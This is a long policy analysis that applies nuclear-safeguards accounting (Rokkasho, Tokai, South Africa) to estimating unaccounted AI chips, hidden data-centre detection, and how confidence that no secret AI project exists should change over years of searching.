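Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, describes how Marvin Miller of MIT applied this formula to Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant in 1990. Assuming a 1% measurement error and one stocktake a year, Miller calculated that the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect was 246 kg of plutonium. The IAEA's goal is to detect the loss of 8 kg, roughly enough for one bomb.

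Miller's result implies a σ of about 75 kg. The detectable loss then depends on how many false alarms and missed losses the inspectors will accept:

| Chance of false alarm | Chance of detection | Loss | At Rokkasho |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 1.64σ | 123 kg |
| 5% | 95% | 3.29σ | 246 kg |
| 1% | 50% | 2.33σ | 174 kg |
| 1% | 95% | 3.97σ | 297 kg |

The glossary now gives 1% as a typical false-alarm rate. Even at a 5% rate, the loss of 8 kg, one bomb's worth, would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%, so the test would be almost useless for detecting such a theft.

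At the same percentage error, a larger plant can lose more material undetected. With a 1% error, the smallest loss a plant can reliably detect is 8 kg if it handles about 240 kg between stocktakes, 33 kg if it handles 1,000 kg, and about 247 kg if it handles 7,500 kg. To detect a loss of 8 kg, Rokkasho would have to reduce its error to about 0.03%.

More frequent stocktakes help, but how much depends on the type of error. If the plant took stock every month, it would handle 625 kg each time and could detect a monthly loss of about 21 kg. A thief who took slightly less than that each month would still remove more than 200 kg a year undetected unless inspectors also added up the monthly results. If the errors were random, they would partly cancel in the total, and the smallest detectable loss over the year would be about 71 kg. If the same faulty instrument caused the same error every month,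 the errors would not cancel, and the smallest detectable loss would still be 247 kg.

An operator who knows the size of the measurement error can exploit it. The glossary describes "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for), in which the operator removes material without falsifying the records and relies on measurement error to explain the shortfall. An operator can also overstate how much material went into waste, which reduces the unexplained amount unless inspectors check the waste.

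A leak at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant showed how slowly accounting can reveal even a large loss that nobody is trying to conceal. According to Lyman, about 190 kg of plutonium leaked from a broken pipe. The plant's safeguards staff noticed an anomaly in March 2005, eight months after the leak began, and confirmed the cause a month later.

### The missing plutonium at Tokai

On 28 January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the reprocessing plant at Tokai had produced 206 kg less plutonium than expected since opening in 1977. The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003) reports that the government denied anyone had illicitly removed plutonium. The plant had extracted 6,890 kg in total, according to Dawn's *Plutonium ‘missing’ at Japanese N-plant* (2003), so the shortfall was about 3%.

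Japan's science ministry (2003) explained the figure in a report on 1 April. Strictly speaking, it was not material unaccounted for but a shipper/receiver difference, which compares what one site says it sent with what another measures on arrival. The power stations had calculated how much plutonium their used fuel contained, while Tokai measured the plutonium after dissolving the fuel. The ministry's report accounts for most of the difference:

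| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Sludge that went from the filters to the waste tanks without passing through the measuring tank | 106 kg |
| Radioactive decay before measurement, which the accounts had ignored until 1994 | 29 kg |
| Material stuck to the metal tubes that had held the fuel | 12 kg |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg |

The largest item came from better analysis of the waste. The ministry found 94 kg of plutonium in the tanks and 17 kg in waste already turned into glass, then subtracted 4 kg that had passed through the measuring tank. After rounding, this left 106 kg.

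The ministry considered the remaining 59 kg, about 0.9% of the 6,890 kg of plutonium processed, reasonable given the errors in measurement and calculation, and the IAEA agreed. The ministry's report gives no standard error. If it were 1% of the plutonium processed, or 69 kg, the 5% alarm level would be 113 kg, well below the original 206 kg and well above 59 kg.

That doesn't prove nobody took any plutonium, because 59 kg is still more than seven times the 8 kg the IAEA aims to detect. The ministry also relied on surveillance, seals and similar measures, and on inspections of the plant. Lyman questions how the ministry could give such precise figures for the plutonium in the waste and the metal tubes, where it is hard to measure.

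The correction took years. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* says the IAEA had inspected the plant since 1977 but only agreed with Japan on random sampling of the waste tanks in 1996. In 1998 it told Japan that the samples didn't match the operator's figures. The IAEA, Japan and the operator worked on better measurements while the plant was shut between 1997 and 2000, and the final figure came three years later. The ministry admitted that the correction had taken too long.

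At a separate fuel plant in Tokai, the operator settled a similar question by taking the equipment apart. Lyman reports that 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for there by 1994, most of it apparently stuck inside the equipment. The instrument for measuring this residue had an error of about 15%, or 10 kg, so inspectors couldn't rule out a loss of 8 kg. The operator at first refused to cut the equipment open, but after the problem became public, it spent $100 million cleaning and replacing equipment. By November 1996, it had reduced the unexplained amount to less than 10 kg.

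### South Africa's first declaration

The IAEA had inspected Tokai from the start, but in South Africa it had to work out what had happened at plants it had never inspected. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. On 30 October, it gave the IAEA its first list of nuclear material and sites, which included the highly enriched uranium from the weapons but didn't mention the weapons.

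IAEA member states asked the agency to verify that the list was complete. Inspectors could measure the uranium on the list, but they also had to establish whether South Africa had made more. They focused on the pilot enrichment plant, which had produced the weapons material by increasing the concentration of uranium-235, the form of uranium that bombs need. The uranium-235 that went into the plant should have equalled the total in the enriched uranium, depleted uranium and losses.

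IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports an "apparent discrepancy" at South Africa's pilot enrichment plant and another at a larger plant that made reactor fuel. The pilot plant's managers had put little value on depleted uranium and had no formal programme for checking how well they measured it. Stumpf (1995), who headed South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, says the depleted uranium filled more than 270 cylinders and contained far more uranium-235 than the highly enriched uranium did. If it contained ten times as much, a 5% measurement error would equal half of the uranium-235 in the highly enriched uranium.

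The inspectors therefore also estimated how much the plant could have produced. Safeguards agreements require operators to keep records for only five years, but South Africa still had many from the mid-1970s. These showed when each part of the plant had been running, what had gone in and out, and how much electricity it had used since 1980. The inspectors checked records at random and looked more closely at periods when production had changed.

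South Africa let the inspectors visit every place they asked to see, including closed plants and a military site. It refused to name the foreign suppliers of some imported uranium, so the inspectors never saw the shipping documents for that uranium. In September 1992 they reported that they had found "no evidence" that South Africa's list was incomplete.

That conclusion was weaker than it sounded. The inspectors had visited Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari Desert, and found no evidence of nuclear weapons tests. But South Africa had dug two test shafts there in the 1970s before abandoning the site. Stumpf says workers put up a corrugated-iron shed over one of them in 1987. The building the inspectors described had corrugated metal walls and a concrete floor, so it may well have been that shed.

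President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons programme in March 1993. The inspectors then compared the weapons makers' records with those of the Atomic Energy Corporation and concluded that all the highly enriched uranium supplied for weapons had been returned before the safeguards agreement took effect. They had not detected the programme, but its disclosure didn't show that any highly enriched uranium had been left out of the original list.

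The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) says the team examined thousands of operating records and greatly reduced the discrepancy at the pilot plant. The team judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium matched what the plant could have made. Neither report gives the size of the discrepancy or its standard error, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The discrepancy at the larger plant was still unresolved, though inspectors had given it lower priority because that plant was designed to make only low-enriched uranium.

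According to Stumpf, comparing records and declared output took 21 months. The broader conclusion that all nuclear material in South Africa was in peaceful use took much longer. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* reports that the IAEA first included South Africa among the countries with this conclusion in its statement for 2010, 19 years after the first declaration and eight years after South Africa adopted an agreement that gave inspectors wider powers. In a statement on the case, the IAEA explained that it had worded its findings cautiously because of the "difficulty, indeed impossibility, of giving categorical statements".

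### How chips differ from nuclear material

Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers. An operator with a complete list could not blame a shortfall on measurement error and would have to explain every missing chip. Nvidia's check of Megaspeed was a test of this kind. As at Tokai, the first explanation for the shortfall was that the count had left out some of the places where stock was held. But missing chips can go unnoticed within the error in the world total, much as missing plutonium can within measurement error.

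With a reliable list, inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip. The IAEA glossary gives a formula for the number of items to inspect:

sample = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items on the list, D is the number missing and β is the acceptable chance that the sample includes none of the missing items. If a data centre has declared 100,000 chips and 1,000 are missing, a random sample of 230 entries from the list has a 90% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 100 are missing, inspectors need a sample of 2,277 for the same chance. The method assumes that inspectors can recognise a false serial number or an empty case, and it can't find chips that were never on the list.

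Making a complete list would be much harder for chips than for nuclear material. South Africa's first declaration covered 15 nuclear sites, whereas companies had bought about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, often through resellers. The IAEA also matches the shipments of nuclear material that one site or country reports with the receipts that another reports, and sends governments the results twice a year. No such system exists for chips, so nobody has had to explain why China recorded server imports from Malaysia worth six times the exports that Malaysia recorded.

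Chips also give off no radiation. Inspectors can identify uranium and plutonium by the gamma rays and neutrons they emit. They can also wipe a surface with a cloth to pick up particles a thousandth of a millimetre across that reveal past work with nuclear material. An empty room that once held AI chips would have no comparable trace, and chips in storage produce no heat.

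## Chips without a known owner: how large a gap could go unnoticed

Epoch AI's estimate of who owns the world's AI chips is the closest thing the AI industry has to the records a nuclear plant keeps of its nuclear material. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory use the estimate to ask how many chips could escape an international agreement. They conclude that nobody can account for "on the order of a million" chips.

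### The ownership ledger

The ledger for the end of 2025 looks like this:

| Owner | H100e |
|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle | 14.3 million |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.55 million |
| All named companies | 15.7 million |
| Chinese companies as a group | 1.12 million |
| Other owners | 3.36 million |
| World total | 20.2 million |

Koopmanschap and Barten describe these figures as numbers of chips, but they are in H100 equivalents (H100e). The entry for China shows this most clearly, because Epoch AI's sales table lists about 3 million Huawei chips and Nvidia chips designed for China, which come to only 1.1 million H100e. A gap of a million H100e could therefore be a million H100s or 400,000 B200s.

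The named companies' chips are also less firmly traced than the table suggests. For the five largest owners, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from revenue, without a direct count. It starts from Nvidia's statements that its biggest cloud customers account for about half of its data centre revenue, and divides that half between the companies using analysts' estimates. It then adjusts the shares to fit the companies' capital spending and multiplies each one by its own estimate of Nvidia's sales. If the five companies' share of Nvidia's 2025 sales was five percentage points lower than Epoch AI assumes, about 400,000 H100e belong to other owners.

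CoreWeave and xAI are exceptions, because Epoch AI estimated their chips from the data centres they run. CoreWeave had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. Epoch AI converted the added power into chips and included some still waiting to be installed. As a check, it calculated that the working chips would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices, compared with the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. But the two companies hold only 9% of the capacity assigned to named owners.

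"Other owners" is what remains after subtracting everyone else from the total. If a front company secretly bought 500,000 H100e from Nvidia, Nvidia's revenue, Epoch AI's world total and its figure for other owners would all rise, and the ledger would show no discrepancy. A clerical error can also inflate the figure for other owners. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly, which had added about a million H100e to that figure. That is as much as Koopmanschap and Barten think is unaccounted for. Their total of 20.2 million matches the corrected ledger.

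Epoch AI has since added an optional category for chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI assumes these chips didn't come from the sales it assigns to the largest companies, so they should mostly be among the 3.36 million. The ledger still ends in 2025, while the world's stock has probably doubled to more than 40 million H100e. If the shares have stayed the same, the capacity outside the named companies has grown from 4.5 to about 9 million H100e. But the shares may well have changed. The five largest companies' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but Nvidia said that other customers led its growth in the last quarter of that period.

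### From 4.5 million to one million

Koopmanschap and Barten lower the figure from 4.5 million to about one million by saying that much of the remainder can probably be traced too. They don't show a calculation, but Epoch AI's notes on the owners make a rough one possible.

Chinese companies bought China's 1.12 million H100e through official channels, so at least the country is known. Among the other owners, Tesla has disclosed 120,000 H100e. Many of the rest are neoclouds, newer cloud companies that specialise in AI. CoreWeave, the largest, cites an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 in the United States and Europe combined. If that is right, those 15 have at most about 850,000 H100e in total. "Sovereign AI" projects, which foreign governments promote but companies mostly own, made up 15% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100e.

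Some neoclouds own sovereign AI projects, so these groups overlap. Subtracting all their chips from 3.36 million would leave about 1.2 million H100e if there were no overlap, or about 2 million if the 15 neoclouds' chips were all in sovereign projects. "On the order of a million" is a reasonable guess, though perhaps a little low. Epoch AI's *FAQ* suggests that part of this remainder also has ordinary owners, such as companies that train their own models and US national laboratories.

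This calculation only sorts chips by buyer group, so it can't show that the buyers still have them. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, 660,000 H100e, would be between a third and just over half of the remainder. Some smuggled chips probably also passed through companies in the groups already subtracted.

Koopmanschap and Barten also treat the million as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, which is harder to justify because it assumes that known owners hide nothing. The ledger records who owns chips, not where they are, so a government could move part of a known company's stock to a secret site without changing any entry. The limit also excludes chips from designers that Epoch AI doesn't cover, which could add up to about 2 million H100e.

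However, a million is probably far too high a limit for a single site. The chips without a known owner must belong to many different buyers, and someone would have to gather nearly all of them in one place to reach that number. The site would need about as much power as Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

### The smallest shortfall that would stand out

Suppose that inspectors obtained a complete and accurate list of the chips that every declared owner held, and compared it with the estimated total of 20.2 million H100e. The test for missing nuclear material gives the shortfall they could reliably detect as 3.29 times the standard error of the total, with a 5% chance of a false alarm:

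| Standard error of the total | Shortfall with a 50% chance of detection | Shortfall with a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 660,000 H100e | 1.3 million H100e |
| 5% | 1.7 million H100e | 3.3 million H100e |
| 10% | 3.3 million H100e | 6.6 million H100e |

With a 5% error, the limit is almost as large as the whole category of chips held by other owners. If all of those chips were missing from the inspectors' list, there would still be about a 5% chance that the test raised no alarm.

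Epoch AI gives intervals for individual chips and quarters, not for the total, so they don't settle which row applies. The interval for the B200 in early 2025, for example, implies a standard error of about 10%. Together, the intervals in Epoch AI's January 2026 sales table imply a standard error for the total of about 11% if every estimate is wrong in the same direction, and about 2% if all the errors are independent.

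The errors are probably partly correlated. Epoch AI uses the same price range for a chip in several successive quarters, so an error in that price would affect all of them. But it would have little bearing on the estimate for Google's TPUs, whose price Epoch AI estimates separately. Mistakes in dividing Nvidia's revenue between chips partly cancel, because assigning too much revenue to one chip leaves too little for another.

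Past corrections suggest that a standard error of about 5% is realistic. Epoch AI's total for Nvidia's two main generations was about 7% below the company's own figures. Its revision of TPU capacity in January 2026 raised the world total by roughly 5%, and its correction for Amazon's chips two months later lowered it by nearly 4%. These are only the errors found so far, so 10% is possible and 2% looks too optimistic.

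A hidden stock of one to two million H100e could therefore have existed at the end of 2025 without contradicting any public figure. A hidden stock closer to 3 million is conceivable, but only if many of the known neoclouds and sovereign projects were fronts or had passed on their chips. These figures estimate how much could go unnoticed, and most of the chips without a known owner probably belong to ordinary owners. The amount that could go unnoticed also grows with the total number of chips. With the same 5% error, the smallest reliably detectable shortfall in 40 million H100e is 6.6 million.

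Real inspectors would do worse than the table suggests, because their list of declared chips would also contain errors. Today they would have no such list. They couldn't use Epoch AI's ledger instead, because it calculates most owners' holdings as shares of the same total. If that total were 5% too high, most of the holdings would be too high as well, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal the error.

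### How small the hidden sites would have to be

Someone with a million hidden H100e would also have to put them somewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten rate how well different methods would find sites of four sizes:

| Site | If nobody is hiding it | If somebody is hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | Satellites, aircraft and electricity records all work | All three work only partly |
| 10,000 H100e | Satellites and aircraft work, electricity records partly | None of the three works |
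| 1,000 H100e | Satellites fail, aircraft and electricity records work partly | None of the three works |
| 100 H100e | None of the three works | None of the three works |

Koopmanschap and Barten's ratings for sites that nobody is hiding mostly follow from the size of the cooling equipment and the number of other buildings that use as much power. Their ratings for hidden sites rely more on judgement. They say active concealment needs more investigation and the range of what is possible is very uncertain.

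They also admit that the 10,000 H100e threshold rests on one study, Clymer's small test of a computer program on satellite images. They think this study is enough to show that detection is possible at that size, but not how small a site investigators could find with more effort. Intelligence agencies may do better than published research.

Other methods could help in some cases. Whistleblowers might reveal a site of any size, but a smaller site employs fewer people who could talk. Monitoring internet traffic could miss a training run. The chips constantly exchange data, but nearly all of that traffic stays inside the building, and an operator can disconnect the training network from the internet entirely.

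A million H100e would need 100 sites of 10,000 H100e each, or 1,000 sites of 1,000 each. Sites this small would be hard to find from above, but each one needs staff, a building and a power supply, so spreading the chips across more sites gives investigators more chances to find one. If each of 100 sites had a 2% chance of discovery in a year, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one would be 87%. However, finding one small site might not reveal the other 99.

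### What hidden chips could train

The computation available to a hidden project is:

operations = number of H100e × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

At the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second, 100,000 H100e running for 100 days at 40% utilisation perform about 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations. With 8-bit arithmetic, the result is 6.8 × 10²⁶.

A hidden site of 100,000 H100e would have far more computing capacity than some capable models need for training. Unemployment Labs' best estimates are that the recent Chinese models trained on Blackwell chips each needed only about 1,250 to 7,500 H100e for two to three months, so the site would have at least 13 times the capacity that any of those runs used.

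The hidden site would probably fall well short of the largest training runs, however. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. According to Epoch AI, the computation used for leading models has grown by a factor of four to five a year, although there is little data on closed models since early 2025. If that growth has continued, the largest runs at the end of 2026 use roughly 4 to 8 × 10²⁷ operations, or 10 to 25 times as many as the site could perform in 100 days with 16-bit arithmetic. If better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of three a year (the low end of published estimates), the site could match today's largest runs in two to three years.

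A hidden stock of one to two million H100e could match them now, if its owner could use all the chips together. It would also be about as large as the stock a leading AI company had available at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was then using 1.7 million H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.2 million, and that Anthropic was using 1.2 million.

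Final training runs are only part of what those companies do with their chips. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing capacity roughly equally between serving users and research, including training. In 2024, most of its research capacity went to experiments. A secret project would have no users to serve, but with 100,000 H100e it would have only about a ninth of the research capacity that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Reproducing published methods would be much easier for such a project than discovering new ones.

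The amount of computation that matters to an agreement depends on where the agreement sets its limit, and proposals differ by a factor of 1,000. Koopmanschap and Barten list four that would prohibit training runs above a certain size. The strictest is the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The others are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. The last column shows how many H100e would reach each limit in 100 days under the same assumptions as above, with 16-bit arithmetic:

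| Proposal | Largest training run allowed | H100e needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement* | 10²⁴ operations | 290 |
| *Toward a Global Regime* | 10²⁵ operations | 2,900 |
| *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ operations | 290,000 |

A site large enough to exceed either of the two lower limits could look like an ordinary commercial building from above. Exceeding the highest limit in 100 days would take about 29 sites with 10,000 H100e each. An operator with 100,000 H100e could exceed it in about 290 days, or roughly half that time with 8-bit arithmetic.

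*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* also limit a cluster's computing speed, to 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second respectively, or about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed. Satellites have a reasonable chance of finding sites that large if nobody is hiding them. The strictest proposal would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, which no search of buildings could enforce.

### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

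Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. They argue that these may be hard to detect, and that developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. The supply chain, by contrast, passes through only a few factories. They would still monitor data centres, but expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

Under their plan, governments first establish where all the chips are, through declarations, inspections and factory monitoring, and then make sure the chips stay there. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras, which requires access to the buildings but no new technology. Alternatively, a chip's approximate location could be verified by having it exchange signals with servers around the world, since the delay limits how far the chip can be from each server. The chip would sign its replies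 with a secret digital key, but anyone who extracted the key could use another device to reply in its place.

A register with one wrong entry in a thousand would leave only 20,000 H100e in doubt in a stock of 20 million, compared with the 3.3 million that could go undetected with today's estimates.

But the register would have to follow chips beyond their first buyer. TSMC knew it had sold its wafers to Sophgo, and the dies still ended up with Huawei. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a register of chip locations, but only three include inspections of chip factories and only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips. Without such checks, a register that was accurate on the day of sale could soon be wrong.

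A country outside the agreement could also run its own factories. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a covert chip factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centres its chips would supply. Their argument is persuasive for the most advanced chips but less reassuring for known factories whose owners refuse inspections, since small errors in the assumed yield can hide hundreds of thousands of chips. They propose halting production at any factory that inspectors can't track, but they don't analyse how the United States and China would check each other's compliance.

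The biggest weakness of tracking is that it misses chips companies bought before it began. If tracking had begun with every new chip in 2026 and world capacity had kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, older chips would make up only 15% of the stock after two years. But they would still amount to up to 20 million H100e, including any already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if tracking keeps new chips out of unmonitored sites, the search for hidden ones is needed only when an agreement begins. That search would have to cover the whole existing gap, using the methods that work worst for small sites.

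## Hidden projects: how confidence should change over the years

An agreement to limit AI would begin with a search for undeclared chips. If governments find nothing in that search or in ten more years of looking, they should become more confident that there is no hidden project, by an amount that depends on how good they are at finding one.

*AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends a policy called Plan A. Under this plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans in every way) and to delay it until 2040. They make AI research public and monitor each other's data centres. In one branch of the scenario, a Chinese project secretly keeps some chips out of the agreement.

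### The hidden project in Plan A

In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project says the hidden project in the story has about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The team thinks the share could be larger. It estimates that a well-run Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (80% confidence interval), or 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million, three times the figure in the story, before allowing for the chance of later detection.

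*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) says that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, also contributed some of the scenario's text. The other 1.5% of chips would be 3 million H100e, just above the top of the team's range. Epoch AI could assign 78% of the world's capacity to named companies at the end of 2025, but Alexander expects governments to do much better because they could use the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

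One reader noted that the hidden project would need until about 2043 to build AI that outperforms top human experts, and until 2044 to reach superintelligence. Without a deal, the leading companies would have reached superintelligence by 2031, about a year after the pause begins. The reader asked why the hidden project should need more than ten years to do one year's work. The team replied that computing capacity drives progress, and the hidden project has far less of it.

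Two other figures from the team allow a rough check. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a list of questions for further research, gives a best guess that ten times less computing capacity makes the final acceleration towards superintelligence six times slower (80% confidence interval 3.5 to 8). In a discussion of *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, a survey of objections to the scenario, a member of the team says that a hidden project would have about 30 times less capacity than the leading laboratories had before the deal. If the slowdown follows the same pattern, it is:

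6^(log₁₀ 30) ≈ 14

One year of work would then take 14 years and end in 2044, as in the story. At the ends of Larsen's interval, it would take about 6 years and end in 2036, or about 22 years and end in 2052. The size of the stock matters just as much. If the factor of 30 applies to 500,000 H100e, a project with 1.5 million would be behind by a factor of only 10 and would finish around 2036. Larsen says that members of the team had different intuitions about hidden projects and that they "continue to have substantial uncertainty".

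### What a quiet year is worth

Let p be the probability that a hidden project exists when the search begins, and h the chance of finding it in any one year if it does exist. After n years without a discovery, the probability that there is a hidden project is:

p(1 − h)^n ÷ [p(1 − h)^n + 1 − p]

The term p(1 − h)^n is the chance that a project exists and has escaped discovery for n years, and 1 − p is the chance that there was never a project. The table starts from p = 30%. All its numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured p or h for hidden AI projects.

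| Years without a discovery | h = 20% | h = 5% | h = 2% | h is either 20% or 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 12% | 25% | 28% | 21% |
| 10 | 4% | 20% | 26% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 13% | 22% | 13% |

The pattern is easier to see in odds. Each quiet year multiplies the odds by 1 − h, so they halve about every 3 years if h is 20% and about every 34 years if h is 2%. A probability of 30% means odds of 3 to 7. Falling from 30% to 5% takes about 9 years if h is 20% and about 41 years if h is 5%.

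In the last column, governments think h is equally likely to be 20% or 2%. The average is 11%, and if they knew h was 11%, ten years without a discovery would lower the probability of a hidden project to 12%. Because they are unsure of h, the probability falls only to 17%, since a poor search would also find nothing. If a project has survived for ten years, there is an 88% chance that h is 2%. Its chance of discovery in the eleventh year is then only about 4%, so further years without a discovery add little confidence.

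Inspectors can solve this problem by trying their methods on sites whose locations are already known and using the results to estimate h. Waiting longer does not solve it. For example, if a hidden project used only sites below 10 megawatts, years of searching with Clymer's satellite classifier, which missed every test site of that size, would provide very little evidence about whether the project existed. South Africa is also a warning, because inspectors visited a site with nuclear test shafts there and reported no sign of weapons tests.

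The formula also assumes that a hidden project exists from the start or not at all. If there is a chance s each year that somebody starts one, the probability never falls to zero. It levels off at:

s(1 − h) ÷ [h(1 − s)]

With s = 1%, this is 4% if h is 20% and 19% if h is 5%. So with the weaker search, even a century without a discovery would leave almost a one in five chance that a project exists.

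### Discovery before the project finishes

For an agreement, it also matters whether inspectors find a project before it succeeds. The next table shows the chance that an existing project would stay hidden until each of the three finishing dates in Larsen's estimate. The values of h are again illustrative.

| Project finishes in | Years hidden | Still hidden if h = 20% | Still hidden if h = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
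| 2036 | 6 | 26% | 74% |
| 2044 | 14 | 4% | 49% |
| 2052 | 22 | 0.7% | 32% |

A good search has more time to find a hidden project that moves slowly. But if the search is poor, even a project that takes 14 years has about an even chance of finishing before anyone finds it.

In the discussion of *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, the team member puts the chance that a hidden project reaches expert-beating AI undetected before 2040 at around 10%. This estimate depends on both how fast the project is and how likely it is to be discovered. If the project were certain to be fast enough, a 10% chance of staying hidden for ten years would mean an h of about 21%. But the project in the story is too slow to get there before 2043. If it had only a 25% chance of being fast enough, a 40% chance of staying hidden would give the same 10%, and h would be about 9%. So we can't tell from the 10%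 figure alone how effective the team expects the search to be.

A missed project also becomes more dangerous over time, even as the probability that one exists falls. With h at 20%, that probability is 26% after one quiet year, when a hidden project would have achieved little. After ten quiet years it is 4%, but a project that was still hidden could be close to success. Governments that searched less as they became more confident would be doing so when a missed project was most dangerous.

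### What raises the chance of discovery

Several independent detection methods are better than one. If inspectors, informants and intelligence agencies each independently had an 8% chance of finding a project in a given year, the chance that at least one of them would find it would be 22%. If all three depended on the same clue, that chance would still be 8%.

The chance that an informant comes forward depends on how many people know about the project. If each person had a 0.05% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 100 people would have a 5% chance of exposure each year and one with 500 people a 22% chance. Clear rules make an informant's evidence more useful. Under the strictest draft treaty, which has a threshold of 16 H100s, an informant would only have to show that an undeclared cluster existed, without proving what it was for.

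An audit of old sales records can greatly reduce p at the start of an agreement. But once auditors have traced every sale they can, repeating the audit each year adds almost nothing. New satellite images of the same buildings also add almost nothing unless something has changed. The yearly chance of discovery stays high only if each year's search covers something new.

The chance that inspectors keep missing a hidden site depends on how they choose which buildings to visit. Suppose the site is on a list of 1,000 suspicious buildings, and inspectors visit 100 of them a year. If they choose at random from the whole list each year, they have a 35% chance of missing the site for ten years. If they never visit the same building twice, they will reach it by the end of the tenth year. But if the site isn't on the list, neither approach will find it.

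Checks on a chip's location mainly reduce s, the chance that a new hidden project starts. If a registered chip stops replying, inspectors have a reason to ask its owner why, but the checks can't show where the chip has gone. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could also fake its replies. The checks can't find chips that disappeared before registration began.

The chance of discovery may rise over time. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the scenario, says that AI will be of little help with enforcement when the deal starts but much more useful later. A reader of the scenario suggested several other reasons why untracked chips might become rarer:

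- Hiding chips may become less socially acceptable.
- New leaders or staff may disagree with the project or leak its existence.
- Owners may be tempted to sell their chips to buy-back programmes.
- Intelligence agencies will have had longer to look.

AI Futures Project expects governments in the scenario to be very confident by 2040 that no hidden project exists. The two main reasons are reliable lie detectors, which appear in 2037, and ways to check what an AI system is doing without revealing its owner's secrets. Suppose h is 5% for the seven years before the lie detectors appear and 50% for the three years after. Starting from 30%, the probability of a hidden project would fall to 23% after seven quiet years and 4% after ten. Without the lie detectors, it would still be 20% after ten.

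The technology may not arrive, though. One of the scenario's authors thinks lie detectors of this kind are about two-thirds likely in a world like Plan A's, and says the case for the plan doesn't depend on them. The team believes inspectors would very probably find a project of 500,000 H100e even without them, but is less sure of this.

Confirming a discovery can be difficult too. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a failed technical check could be caused by cheating, a random hardware error or a software mistake. It cites the false intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating a dispute on ambiguous evidence. Suppose a suspicious signal has a 20% chance of appearing in a year when a hidden project exists and a 5% chance in a year when none does. Governments that had thought a project 12% likely should raise their estimate to 35% after seeing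 the signal, while those that had thought it 4% likely should raise theirs only to 14%. After a long quiet period, most signals of this quality would be false alarms, and officials might dismiss a real one.

### Ageing chips and better algorithms

Hidden chips become a smaller share of the world's computing capacity over time. If the world stock doubled every year after 2029, 500,000 hidden H100e would fall from 0.25% of it to 0.008% in five years. Hidden chips would also fail, and they would be hard to replace under an agreement that tracked new chips. One reader of the scenario believed that most GPUs break after about five years of use. Epoch AI's estimates imply that about 8% fail each year in the central case and a third in the pessimistic one. After five years, about 330,000 of the 500,000 H100e would remain in the central case and 66,000 in the pessimistic one.

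Better algorithms work in the opposite direction, because they let the remaining chips do more. According to RAND, an American research organisation, the computation needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is nearly a threefold improvement each year. If f is the share of chips that fail each year and g is the yearly improvement in algorithms, then:

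effective capacity after n years = starting capacity × [(1 − f) × g]^n

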